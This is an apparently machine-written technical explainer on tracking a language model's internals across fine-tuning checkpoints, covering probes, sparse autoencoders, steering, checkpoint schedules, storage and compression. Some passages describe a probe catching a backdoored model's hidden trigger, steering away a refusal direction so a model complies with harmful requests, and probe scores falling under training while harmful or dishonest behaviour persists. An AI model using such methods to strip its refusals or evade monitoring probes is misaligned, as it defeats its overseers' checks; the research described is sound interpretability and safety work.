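# Tracking a model's internals across fine-tuning checkpoints

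## Checkpoints, fine-tuning and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted in small steps during training. Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens of general text. Then they fine-tune it by training it further on much less data, chosen to make the model answer questions, refuse certain requests or reason at length before it answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given training step.

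Most research on the internals of language models examines the finished model. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) contrasts this with studying how internal mechanisms form and change during training, which requires checkpoints. Researchers repeat one measurement at many checkpoints of the same run, and the resulting series of values is that measurement's trajectory. An endpoint comparison measures the model only before and after fine-tuning.

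### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the answers the developers want. Each training step adjusts the weights to make those answers slightly more probable, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a maths problem, the score can simply be whether the final number is right. The training text in reinforcement learning therefore changes as the model changes, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples.

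Many developers use both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a stage of preference tuning in between, which trains the model on pairs of answers where one is better than the other. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence for an open model with 32 billion weights. Training the base model took about 47 days, and the later stages took about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment on the older OLMo 2 in which researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates during supervised fine-tuning and every 200 steps during reinforcement learning.

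Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where the original layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned layer computes

y = Wx + BAx

and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Give A 16 rows and B 16 columns, and the two together hold 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. On GPT-3 the technique could cut the count of trainable numbers by a factor of 10,000. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the added part contributes nothing at first and step 0 of a LoRA run is the original model. This gives a free check on any trajectory: if the reading at step 0 differs from the reading on the original model, something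 is wrong with the measurement.

Fine-tuning can also change much more than the developers intended. One example is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and sycophancy among the other problems that arise during fine-tuning.

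### What researchers measure

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. A checkpoint's weights are the same for every text, but its activations depend on the text, so a researcher comparing activations across checkpoints runs the same texts through each one.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. Barez and colleagues describe one built for a model that behaved normally until a hidden trigger appeared in its prompt. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts in which the assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers no. They then scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed along that difference. A triggered input outscored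 an ordinary one more than 99 times in 100, although the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Kendiukhov adds that a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself or memorise its training labels.

A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the colour blue or a request for dangerous instructions. Its strength in an activation h is the projection of h onto that direction. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces or several directions at once, so treating each concept as a single direction is a useful approximation.

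Anyone who trains a probe has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the feature directions and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, to keep the number of active features small. People then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it most. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several models or checkpoints at once. They share the same features, but each feature has a separate direction in each model.

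A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task, so it describes how the model computes, while probes and features describe what it represents. The standard example involves two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, A again. The first head has already stored at each position which token came before it. The second, called the induction head, uses that information to find the B that followed the first A and raises the probability that B comes next. Researchers identify such a circuit largely by disabling or replacing parts of the model and checking how the output changes.

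Steering is the corresponding test of whether a direction influences behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv, and observes how the behaviour changes. If adding a "refusal" direction makes the model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones, the direction influences refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering effect may not carry over to other tasks or models, and may work through pathways the model would not normally use.

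### Net change and path length

All of these tools work on a single checkpoint. The reason to apply them to many is arithmetical. The net change in a measurement is the last reading minus the first, and it equals the sum of all the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, rises counting as positive and falls as negative. The path length adds up the sizes of those changes and ignores their signs. Take a feature whose average strength comes out like this:

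| Checkpoint | Reading | Change since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.10 | |
| Early in the run | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Late in the run | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.15 | −0.20 |

The net change is 0.05 and the path length is 0.55. Comparing the endpoints would show only the 0.05, which most people would dismiss as noise, even though the feature was at one point four times as strong as at the start. If a second measurement, such as the share of requests the model refuses, also differs between the endpoints, the comparison can't show which of the two changed first.

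Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which such a rise and fall occurred in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on synthetic sequences. The networks first learned to get the answer from examples in their input, then lost that ability and relied on associations stored in their weights. The training loss (the error that training reduces) kept falling throughout.

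Path length, however, depends on how many checkpoints there are. Without the reading of 0.40, the path in the table shrinks to 0.45. Extra checkpoints can lengthen a path but never shorten it. Measurement noise also adds to the length at every step. If the true value never moves but each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, a hundred intervals still produce a path length of about 2.3 on average. Path lengths are therefore comparable only between runs with similar checkpoint spacing and noise.

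*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) tested whether the path a whole layer takes through training contains useful information that its endpoints lack. At each checkpoint, Krishnagopal recorded how the layer's activations varied across a fixed set of inputs. She measured the distance between successive checkpoints, then divided the total length of the path by the direct distance from first to last, so a ratio of 1 means a straight path. Among networks learning tasks of the same complexity, those with a higher ratio changed more during 30 further passes through the training data, and small disturbances to their weights moved their representations more. The direct distance predicted neither. The experiments used small networks on synthetic data and images, so the result is only a reason to look for the same pattern in language models.

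*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024), however, compared the total distance each weight in a network travelled with its final displacement from its starting point. Random wandering would have produced weights that travelled far but ended up close to where they started. The paper found no such weights, and distance grew in proportion to displacement. For those weights, the endpoints alone would have given a fair idea of the distance travelled.

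### Three questions

Researchers collect trajectories mainly to find out whether something changed suddenly, whether a feature changed its meaning or direction, and whether a lost ability was erased or only suppressed.

A researcher with only two checkpoints can't tell a gradual change from a sudden one. Having many checkpoints makes it possible to look for a phase change, a reorganisation inside the model that takes place within a short span of training steps. The overall training loss is a poor guide to these changes because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it averages over many abilities, and abrupt changes in single abilities can add up to a smooth curve.

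A feature's strength or direction can change between checkpoints, which is called drift. Because of drift, a probe or sparse autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another. When its reading falls, the model may represent the concept more weakly, or just as strongly in a direction that the old probe no longer matches. Comparing only the models before and after fine-tuning leaves the same ambiguity, since a feature that looks new may be an old one that has rotated. Intermediate checkpoints help because features rotate less between neighbouring checkpoints and are easier to follow.

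When a model stops doing something, it may no longer represent the information it needs, or its readout, the later computation that turns an internal representation into output, may have changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a clear case of changed readout in judgments about the authorship of texts. Across six model families, probes transferred between the base and final models with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′, a measure of how many standard deviations separate two classes, though one model lost 0.54 in its top layers on one set of texts. When the researchers swapped activations between checkpoints in two models, they found that from the middle layers onward, the change in judgment came from the positions after the text, not from the text itself. The two endpoint checkpoints were enough to establish this, but finding when the change occurred would require intermediate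 ones. The distinction matters in practice because training a model to "unlearn" something dangerous may, as Barez and colleagues note, suppress the behaviour and leave the knowledge in place.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

The approach grew out of studies of pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models over the course of training and found that induction heads formed within a short window early on, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The evidence that the heads caused the improvement was strong for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described small networks that memorised their training data and learned the general rule only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*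 (2023) worked out the algorithm inside such a network, which had learned addition modulo a prime number, and derived two internal measures that improved continuously before the late jump in performance. Public collections of checkpoints then let people who could not afford to train models do this work. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) extracted circuits at each of the 154 checkpoints.

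Researchers turned to fine-tuning later, and much of the work began by comparing models before and after it. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argued that fine-tuning should be easier to understand than a whole model because it uses far less compute and makes more targeted changes. Comparing the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model, they found features specific to the chat version that responded to false statements by the user or to requests for harmful instructions. Other researchers began to track directions for traits such as sycophancy during fine-tuning. Checkpoints are now easier to get, as Ettinger and colleagues released them from every stage of Olmo 3, including fine-tuning. The Bau Lab, which teaches checkpoint analysis as a course unit, recommends fine-tuning an existing model as a faster and cheaper project than pretraining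 one.

The findings on induction heads, grokking and the Pythia circuits all come from models trained from scratch, and they may not hold for fine-tuning. Pretraining builds circuits from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts with working circuits and may mostly strengthen, weaken or redirect them. Fine-tuning can also use far less data. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while a small LoRA run can end after a few million. Grokking is the most doubtful case, since its results have not been shown to carry over quantitatively even to large-scale pretraining. Barez and colleagues point to differences in dataset size, the number of passes over the data, and the strength of weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Fine-tuning for many passes on a small dataset does resemble the grokking experiments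 in one respect, so it makes sense to check for late changes, but the resemblance is only weak evidence that they will occur.

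## Which checkpoints to save and what storing them costs

Training overwrites the weights at every step, so a researcher has to decide in advance how many checkpoints to save, how to space them, and whether to save more than the weights. They also have to choose which texts to run through all the checkpoints. They can run new texts later if they pick the wrong ones, but they would have to train again to recover a missing checkpoint.

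### Number and spacing

The simplest schedule is to save checkpoints at equal intervals. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved one every 25 steps and one at the end of each run. Their runs lasted about 250 or 750 steps, which gave 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model fastest near the start, but equal intervals space checkpoints the same way throughout the run. One reason for the fast early change is the learning rate, which scales each step. In most of these runs, it rose to its peak over the first 5% of steps and then fell linearly to zero. On that schedule, the first quarter of the run accounts for 41% of the summed learning rate and the last quarter for only 7%. Another reason is that the model's errors on the new data are largest at the start, and early steps tend to correct the same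 errors, so their effects add up instead of cancelling.

Saving few checkpoints early in pretraining can miss when a change happens. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. In the main public run of OLMo 2 1B, this share rose from 43% to 55% between steps 300 and 10,000, with no checkpoint in between. A second run from the same starting weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, shows that most of the rise took place between steps 1,000 and 5,000, a span of about 0.2% of the full pretraining run.

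Many researchers therefore save more often at the start. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) trained a small model for 30,800 steps and saved it at steps 100, 350 and 1,250, then at wider intervals, because behaviour changed fastest early on and saving every step would have taken too much space. The Pythia models have checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000.

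Doubling the interval in this way suits fine-tuning less well, because the learning rate is still close to zero in the first few steps. Here are three ways to place 13 checkpoints in a run of 1,000 steps whose learning rate peaks at step 50:

| Schedule | Steps saved | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0, 83, 167, 250, 333, 417, 500, 583, 667, 750, 833, 917, 1,000 | 84 |
| Doubling | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 750, 1,000 | 256 |
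| Front-loaded | 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150, 225, 325, 450, 600, 800, 1,000 | 200 |

The doubling schedule saves three checkpoints in the first four steps, when the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak. The third schedule is a reasonable default for supervised fine-tuning. If training has several stages, dense saving should restart at the beginning of each one, because each new stage brings new data and usually a new learning-rate schedule.

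The case for concentrating checkpoints early in the run is weaker in reinforcement learning, because a model may find a high-scoring strategy late, which changes the text it trains on. Spacing checkpoints evenly is safer, though saving more of them doesn't always reveal more. Yahia and colleagues measured 26 numbered checkpoints from two reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2 1B, and the highest and lowest bias scores differed by only ten sentence pairs out of 1,677.

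### What happens with fewer checkpoints

Chang and colleagues tested whether one of their conclusions depended on how many checkpoints they had. They were comparing two ways to choose which checkpoint to keep: take the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples, or simply take the last. Across 75 runs, the lowest-loss checkpoint was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last one. They then repeated the comparison on thinner grids, always keeping the final checkpoint:

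| Checkpoints kept | Average per run | Accuracy relative to the last checkpoint (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.84 | −0.76 | −1.32 to −0.22 |
| Every second | 7.60 | −0.84 | −1.40 to −0.32 |
| Every third | 5.60 | −0.77 | −1.29 to −0.29 |
| Every fourth | 4.80 | −0.57 | −1.15 to −0.04 |

The conclusion held at about five checkpoints per run, but only just, since the last interval nearly reaches zero.

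This is reassuring for anyone who averages a broad trend over many runs, but much less so for anyone relying on a single internal reading. Keeping every fourth checkpoint leaves gaps of 100 steps in runs of about 250, and a feature could rise and fall within such a gap without showing up in any saved checkpoint.

You can test the checkpoint spacing of any trajectory by dropping every second reading and checking whether the conclusion changes. If it changes, the original spacing was probably too coarse as well, but an unchanged conclusion doesn't rule out that something happened between the original checkpoints.

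### A fixed set of inputs

The safest way to give every checkpoint the same texts is to prepare them before training, keep them out of the training data and store them in tokenised form. Some should relate to the fine-tuning task and some should not, so that task-specific changes can be distinguished from a general shift in the activations. The texts should also include fixed answers, because if each checkpoint writes its own, the readings will reflect changes in the text as well as in the model.

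Every checkpoint must also be able to handle the inputs. Yahia and colleagues tried a multiple-choice test of bias and found that early checkpoints often failed to produce a valid answer. Two of the models had a strong tendency to pick certain answer letters, which pushed their bias scores towards zero. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed sentences avoids both problems. In fine-tuning, the chat format can cause similar trouble, because a base model's training data may have contained few of the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Running the texts with and without those markers shows how much of a change comes from the format.

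When looking for a peak, it helps to split the inputs in half, using one half to locate the peak and the other to measure it. The highest of a dozen noisy readings is likely to be too high. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint using half of their test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other.

### Optimizer state and rerunning an interval

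The weights are enough to measure a checkpoint, but not to continue training from it as if nothing had happened. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients (estimates of how the loss responds to each weight) into weight changes. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, called moments. With common settings, and leaving out minor corrections, each step computes

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

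v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − ηm/√v

where g is the gradient, w the weight and η the learning rate. The first average reflects roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs.

If a researcher restarts from the weights alone, Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v) reset to zero. Adam corrects for this zero start, and on the first step the correction makes m/√v equal to plus or minus 1 for nearly every weight. Each of those weights then moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. In the middle of a run, gradients from different steps partly cancel in m, so most weights move less. The restart therefore disturbs the model in the interval the researcher wanted to examine.

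A researcher who also saves the optimizer state can save fewer checkpoints and fill in the gaps later. If a reading jumps between two checkpoints 83 steps apart, rerunning those steps and saving every fifth one gives 16 new checkpoints for about 8% of the original training compute. The rerun also needs the same data order, position in the learning-rate schedule and random-number state. Its final weights should match the next saved checkpoint exactly or very closely. Otherwise, the new readings come from a different run. Matching the checkpoint is harder in reinforcement learning, where a tiny numerical difference can change one sampled token, then the rest of the answer, and so the training data.

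*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* restarted OLMo 2 1B from the public checkpoint at the end of its first pretraining stage, using a download that included the optimizer state. Four blocks of the downloaded weights matched the more widely used Hugging Face copy bit for bit.

### The storage sum

Llama 3.1 8B has about 8.03 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, one copy takes 16 GB and 13 copies take 209 GB.

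Saving everything needed to resume training takes seven times as much space as saving the 2-byte weights alone. Many training programs also keep a 4-byte master copy of each weight, because 2-byte numbers are too coarse to accumulate small updates. In the common BF16 format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At the peak learning rate Chang and colleagues used to fine-tune all the weights, one step moves a weight by roughly 0.00002, so rounding would usually erase the change. The master copy and Adam's two averages add 12 bytes per weight, for a total of 14.

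LoRA checkpoints need much less storage if only the adapters are saved. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter on the query matrix has 131,072 numbers, as in the earlier example, and one on the smaller value matrix (4,096 by 1,024) has 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920. Across all 32 layers, the adapters have about 6.8 million numbers.

| What is saved | One checkpoint | 13 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
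| All weights, 2 bytes each | 16 GB | 209 GB |
| All weights with master copy and optimizer state | 112 GB | 1.46 TB |
| LoRA adapter, 2 bytes per number | 14 MB | 177 MB |
| LoRA adapter with master copy and optimizer state | 95 MB | 1.2 GB |

With LoRA, there is little reason to save fewer checkpoints to reduce storage. Saving the adapter after every one of 1,000 steps would take about 14 GB, less than one copy of the full model.

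For full fine-tuning, a sensible compromise is to save the weights at all 13 points and the optimizer state at only four. This takes about 0.6 TB. A rerun starts from the nearest earlier checkpoint that has the full state.

### Compressing the differences

Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so storing each one in full wastes space. Delta compression stores one full copy and only the differences from it for the rest. It can be lossless, recovering every bit of the original, or lossy, recovering an approximation.

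ZipLLM compresses models losslessly. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version called zLLM. The system compares a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's bit by bit, writing 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Fine-tuning mostly changes the last bits of each number and almost never its sign, so the result is largely zeros and an ordinary compression program can shrink it. The system also stores identical files and identical blocks of weights only once.

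This saved 49.5% of the space on 1,742 models from Hugging Face. *ZipLLM*, a later presentation by Wang, Lan and colleagues, reported a typical reduction of about 50% from the delta compression step and 58% for a large group of models. At 50%, the 209 GB would shrink to about 105 GB. Checkpoints from one run might compress better, since neighbours should differ less than a finished model differs from its base. The 1,742 models were a random sample of public repositories, so they don't show whether this is true.

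FM-Delta, another lossless method, also stores the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base. According to Wang and colleagues, it processes only about 100 MB per second and doesn't support BF16, the format that takes up most of the space on Hugging Face. Their own system restores models at 1,220 MB per second on a 48-core machine, so a 16 GB checkpoint takes about 13 seconds.

Lossy methods save far more. BitDelta, which Liu, Xiao and colleagues, in *BitDelta*, introduced in 2024, keeps one bit per weight for most of the model. If Δ is the difference between a fine-tuned weight matrix and the original, BitDelta stores

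Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ)

where α is a single number for the whole matrix, initially the average size of the entries in Δ. A short calibration then adjusts each α until the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model as closely as possible. For Llama 2 7B this reduced a 13.48 GB model to a difference of 1.24 GB. On the chat version, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, went from 45.3 to 45.0, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 22.7 to 20.2.

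*Inshrinkerator* (Agrawal, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) compresses checkpoints during training. It sets the least important weights to zero, keeps a few at high precision and sorts the rest into a small number of bins. This made checkpoints 26 to 39 times smaller, and training could restart from them up to ten times with a negligible effect on final accuracy.

### Whether lossy copies preserve small drift

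A copy that keeps task accuracy may still lose the small changes in features that a trajectory is meant to show. Accuracy depends only on the final output, and BitDelta's calibration also matches only outputs. The benchmarks that Liu and colleagues report don't measure whether those changes in features are preserved.

Storing only the sign of each weight change and a shared scale α may lose too much detail to track a model between checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that weight changes from fine-tuning follow a bell-shaped curve around zero. If that curve is a normal distribution, the error in Δ̂ before calibration is about 60% as large as Δ itself. The sign also discards most of what happens between neighbouring checkpoints. If a weight is 0.001 above its starting value at one checkpoint and 0.003 above it at the next, its stored bit is the same both times, and only the shared α can reflect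 the increase. Inshrinkerator similarly loses any movement within a bin. Its high compression relies on most weights staying in the same bin from one checkpoint to the next.

A researcher can test whether lossy compression hides changes in a feature by keeping two neighbouring checkpoints in full, making a compressed copy of each, and running the fixed inputs through all four versions. If compression shifts the feature's reading by as much as the reading changed between the two originals, the lossy copies are useless for tracking that feature. Lossless storage is safer until someone has run this test on the feature.

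### Taking readings during training

Another option is to measure the model while it trains, without saving the weights. The training program pauses every few steps, runs the fixed inputs, records the readings and continues. Readings of 100 features on 1,000 texts come to 100,000 numbers, or 400 KB at 4 bytes each, so even recording them at every step takes little space. Saving the full activations can take far more.

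A researcher who saves only measurements, and not the weights, has to know in advance what to measure. Without the weights, nobody can later try a new probe on a fresh set of texts, train a crosscoder, trace a circuit or test a direction by steering. If the measurement code turns out to have a bug, the measurements can't be redone.

Combining the two approaches, with frequent readings and occasional full checkpoints, avoids most of these losses. The program can also hold the last few checkpoints temporarily and keep them permanently if a reading jumps. If an interval becomes interesting only later, the researcher can rerun it from an earlier checkpoint saved with optimizer state.

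### Public checkpoints from post-training

Using public checkpoints avoids the cost of training, but few collections cover the stages after pretraining in detail. Pythia, the best-known, covers only pretraining. *BODHI* (2026) notes that popular vendors don't release intermediate checkpoints from post-training. It therefore releases its own, trained from Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM3 base models.

More often, developers release one checkpoint per stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such sets for Tülu 3, Zephyr, and several sizes of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. *Coopshift* (2026) uses seven model families, including SmolLM2, InternLM2 and DeepSeekMath, each with a base checkpoint, one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from after further training. These sets can show which stage brought a change, but not when it happened within the stage.

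| Collection | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Final checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Every 200 steps to step 2,600, in each of two stages |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero Code | None | None | Numbered steps across at least 2,400 steps |
| OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Tülu 3 8B | Final checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
| Zephyr 7B | Final checkpoint | Final checkpoint | None |

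The most closely spaced public checkpoints come from reinforcement learning, so a researcher who wants to follow supervised fine-tuning step by step will usually have to run the training themselves.

Public checkpoints also contain errors. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) left out Pythia 2.8B because some of that model's checkpoints had duplicate weights. Yahia and colleagues found three early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B that performed like an untrained model, although the checkpoints around them did not. They also found that post-training of OLMo 2 1B started from the last mid-training checkpoint, which differs from the released base model. Anyone who uses the released base model as step 0 would therefore count that difference as an effect of fine-tuning. Comparing file hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) reveals duplicates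 and mismatches like these, and a quick test of each checkpoint's loss on ordinary text reveals the broken ones.

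## Following one concept with a probe

The simplest trajectory follows one concept at one layer. The researcher fits a linear probe, which scores activations along a single direction, and records at each checkpoint how well it separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

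### Texts, token position and layer

The labelled texts determine what the probe detects. If all the harmful requests mention weapons and none of the harmless ones do, a probe can score well by detecting weapon words. XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, makes this harder by using the same alarming words in both classes. For example, it pairs a question about how to kill a Python process with one about how to kill a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on this set and tested them only on prompt types absent from their training data. Near-copies of a text should also stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the probe can score well by recognising them.

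An activation reflects only the tokens up to its position, so a probe for a property of the whole text has to use activations at or near the end. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) used the last token of each statement for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Either works, as long as the position is the same at every checkpoint.

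To choose the layer, the researcher can fit a probe at each layer on most of the training texts and score it on the rest. Scoring probes on the texts used to fit them is a much weaker test. Nutter and colleagues kept the layers of Qwen3 14B whose probes reached an AUC of at least 0.95 on their training data, and these probes averaged 1.000. When they left one of the four subjects out of training and tested on it, the average was 0.947 and the worst result was 0.615.

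### Two ways to fit a probe

The earlier probe for the model with a hidden trigger was a difference-of-means probe. If μ₁ is the average activation of the texts with the concept and μ₀ the average of the texts without it, this kind of probe scores a new activation h as follows:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

score = v · h

There are no settings to tune. A logistic probe instead learns a weight vector w and an offset b, and turns the score into a probability:

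p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting minimises the average of −log p over texts with the concept and −log(1 − p) over texts without it, plus a penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. The penalty matters because an activation usually has more numbers than the training set has texts. Tsatsos, for example, had 450 prompts and activations of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only scores on held-out texts are informative.

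The logistic probe can score higher because it accounts for the noise in each direction. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 1 along each of two axes, with independent noise whose standard deviation is 1 on the first axis and 3 on the second. The difference of means weights both axes equally and reaches an AUC of 0.67. The best linear probe puts most of its weight on the less noisy axis and reaches 0.77. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before taking the difference of means closes most of this gap, unless the noise is correlated across coordinates.

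The difference of means is easier to interpret than logistic probe weights when measuring how far a concept's direction has turned between checkpoints, because logistic weights also depend on the regularization penalty. Tsatsos used logistic probes to detect the concept and differences of means to measure angles.

### Frozen or refitted

The main choice is whether to fit the probe once or at every checkpoint. A frozen probe, usually fitted at step 0, tests whether the original direction still predicts the concept. A refitted probe tests whether the concept is still linearly readable in any direction at that layer. Running both takes little extra compute because they use the same activations.

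| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The old direction still works |
| Falls | Steady | The concept is still readable, but the old direction no longer fits |
| Falls | Falls | The concept has become harder to read linearly at this layer |
| Steady | Rises | The layer has gained readable information outside the old direction |

If the frozen probe's accuracy holds steady and the refitted probe's accuracy falls, the refitting has probably gone wrong, since it could have arrived at the old direction.

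Freezing a probe means freezing its preprocessing too. If the probe standardises activations, it must keep the means and standard deviations from step 0. Recomputing them at each checkpoint cancels any overall shift in the activations, which is part of what the frozen probe should detect.

A frozen probe is a poor measure when training uses its score as a target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower the scores of probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. It warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the behaviour persists, so it also tried probes that continue training from their previous weights after each model update, and probes fitted from scratch.

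### An example from reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared frozen and refitted probes on public checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model trained on coding tasks with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The prompts used for probing were unrelated to code. Each one assigned a one-word task to each of several names, added distracting words, and then asked for one name's task. The probe had to identify that task from the activation at the last token.

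| | Base model | End of the run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe accuracy | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Refitted probe accuracy | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

The frozen probe's accuracy fell at every sampled checkpoint. By the end it was 0.078 below the refitted probe's, so about half of the frozen probe's drop came from a mismatch between the old probe and the new activations. Someone using only the frozen probe would have overestimated how much less readable the information had become. The refitted probe's drop is less certain, because another measurement on checkpoints from this training found no clear trend in refitted accuracy.

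The two probes can't show whether the 0.078 comes from rotation and the 0.072 from lost information. In a simple example, a concept separates the classes by 2 on one axis and 1 on another, with noise of standard deviation 1 on each. The best probe uses both axes and has an AUC of 0.94. If fine-tuning erases the concept from the first axis and leaves only noise there, the frozen probe drops to 0.62, while a refitted one, which relies on the second axis, reaches 0.76. The frozen probe does worse than the refitted one even though nothing has moved to a new direction. Fine-tuning that weakened the concept and also turned its direction by 63° would give the same two AUCs.

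A drop in the refitted probe's performance is also ambiguous, because the information may be gone, may have moved to another layer or token, or may have taken a form that no linear probe can read. Fitting a small nonlinear probe and repeating the measurement at other layers can test some of these possibilities.

### Realigning the activations

A more direct test of whether the old information remains is to run the same unlabelled texts through both checkpoints, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations. If the original score returns, the new checkpoint still contains the information the old probe used. A partial recovery is weaker evidence. In the two-axis example, the map could raise the frozen probe's score from 0.62 to 0.76 by predicting the first axis from the second, but it couldn't restore the original 0.94.

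Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that frozen probes on small models fell close to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with an added shift restored their performance in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so "rotation" describes the change in activations only loosely. Dingeto also found that training a model to make its activations easier to reconstruct from a text description removed details that probes could previously read. Even newly fitted probes lost accuracy, although the model predicted text as well as before.

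### How well probes transfer

Tsatsos tested whether probes still work after distillation, which here meant fine-tuning a base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. He fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to the distilled versions. He also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

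| Base model | AUC on base model, XSTest | Change after distillation, XSTest | Change after distillation, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | −0.015 |

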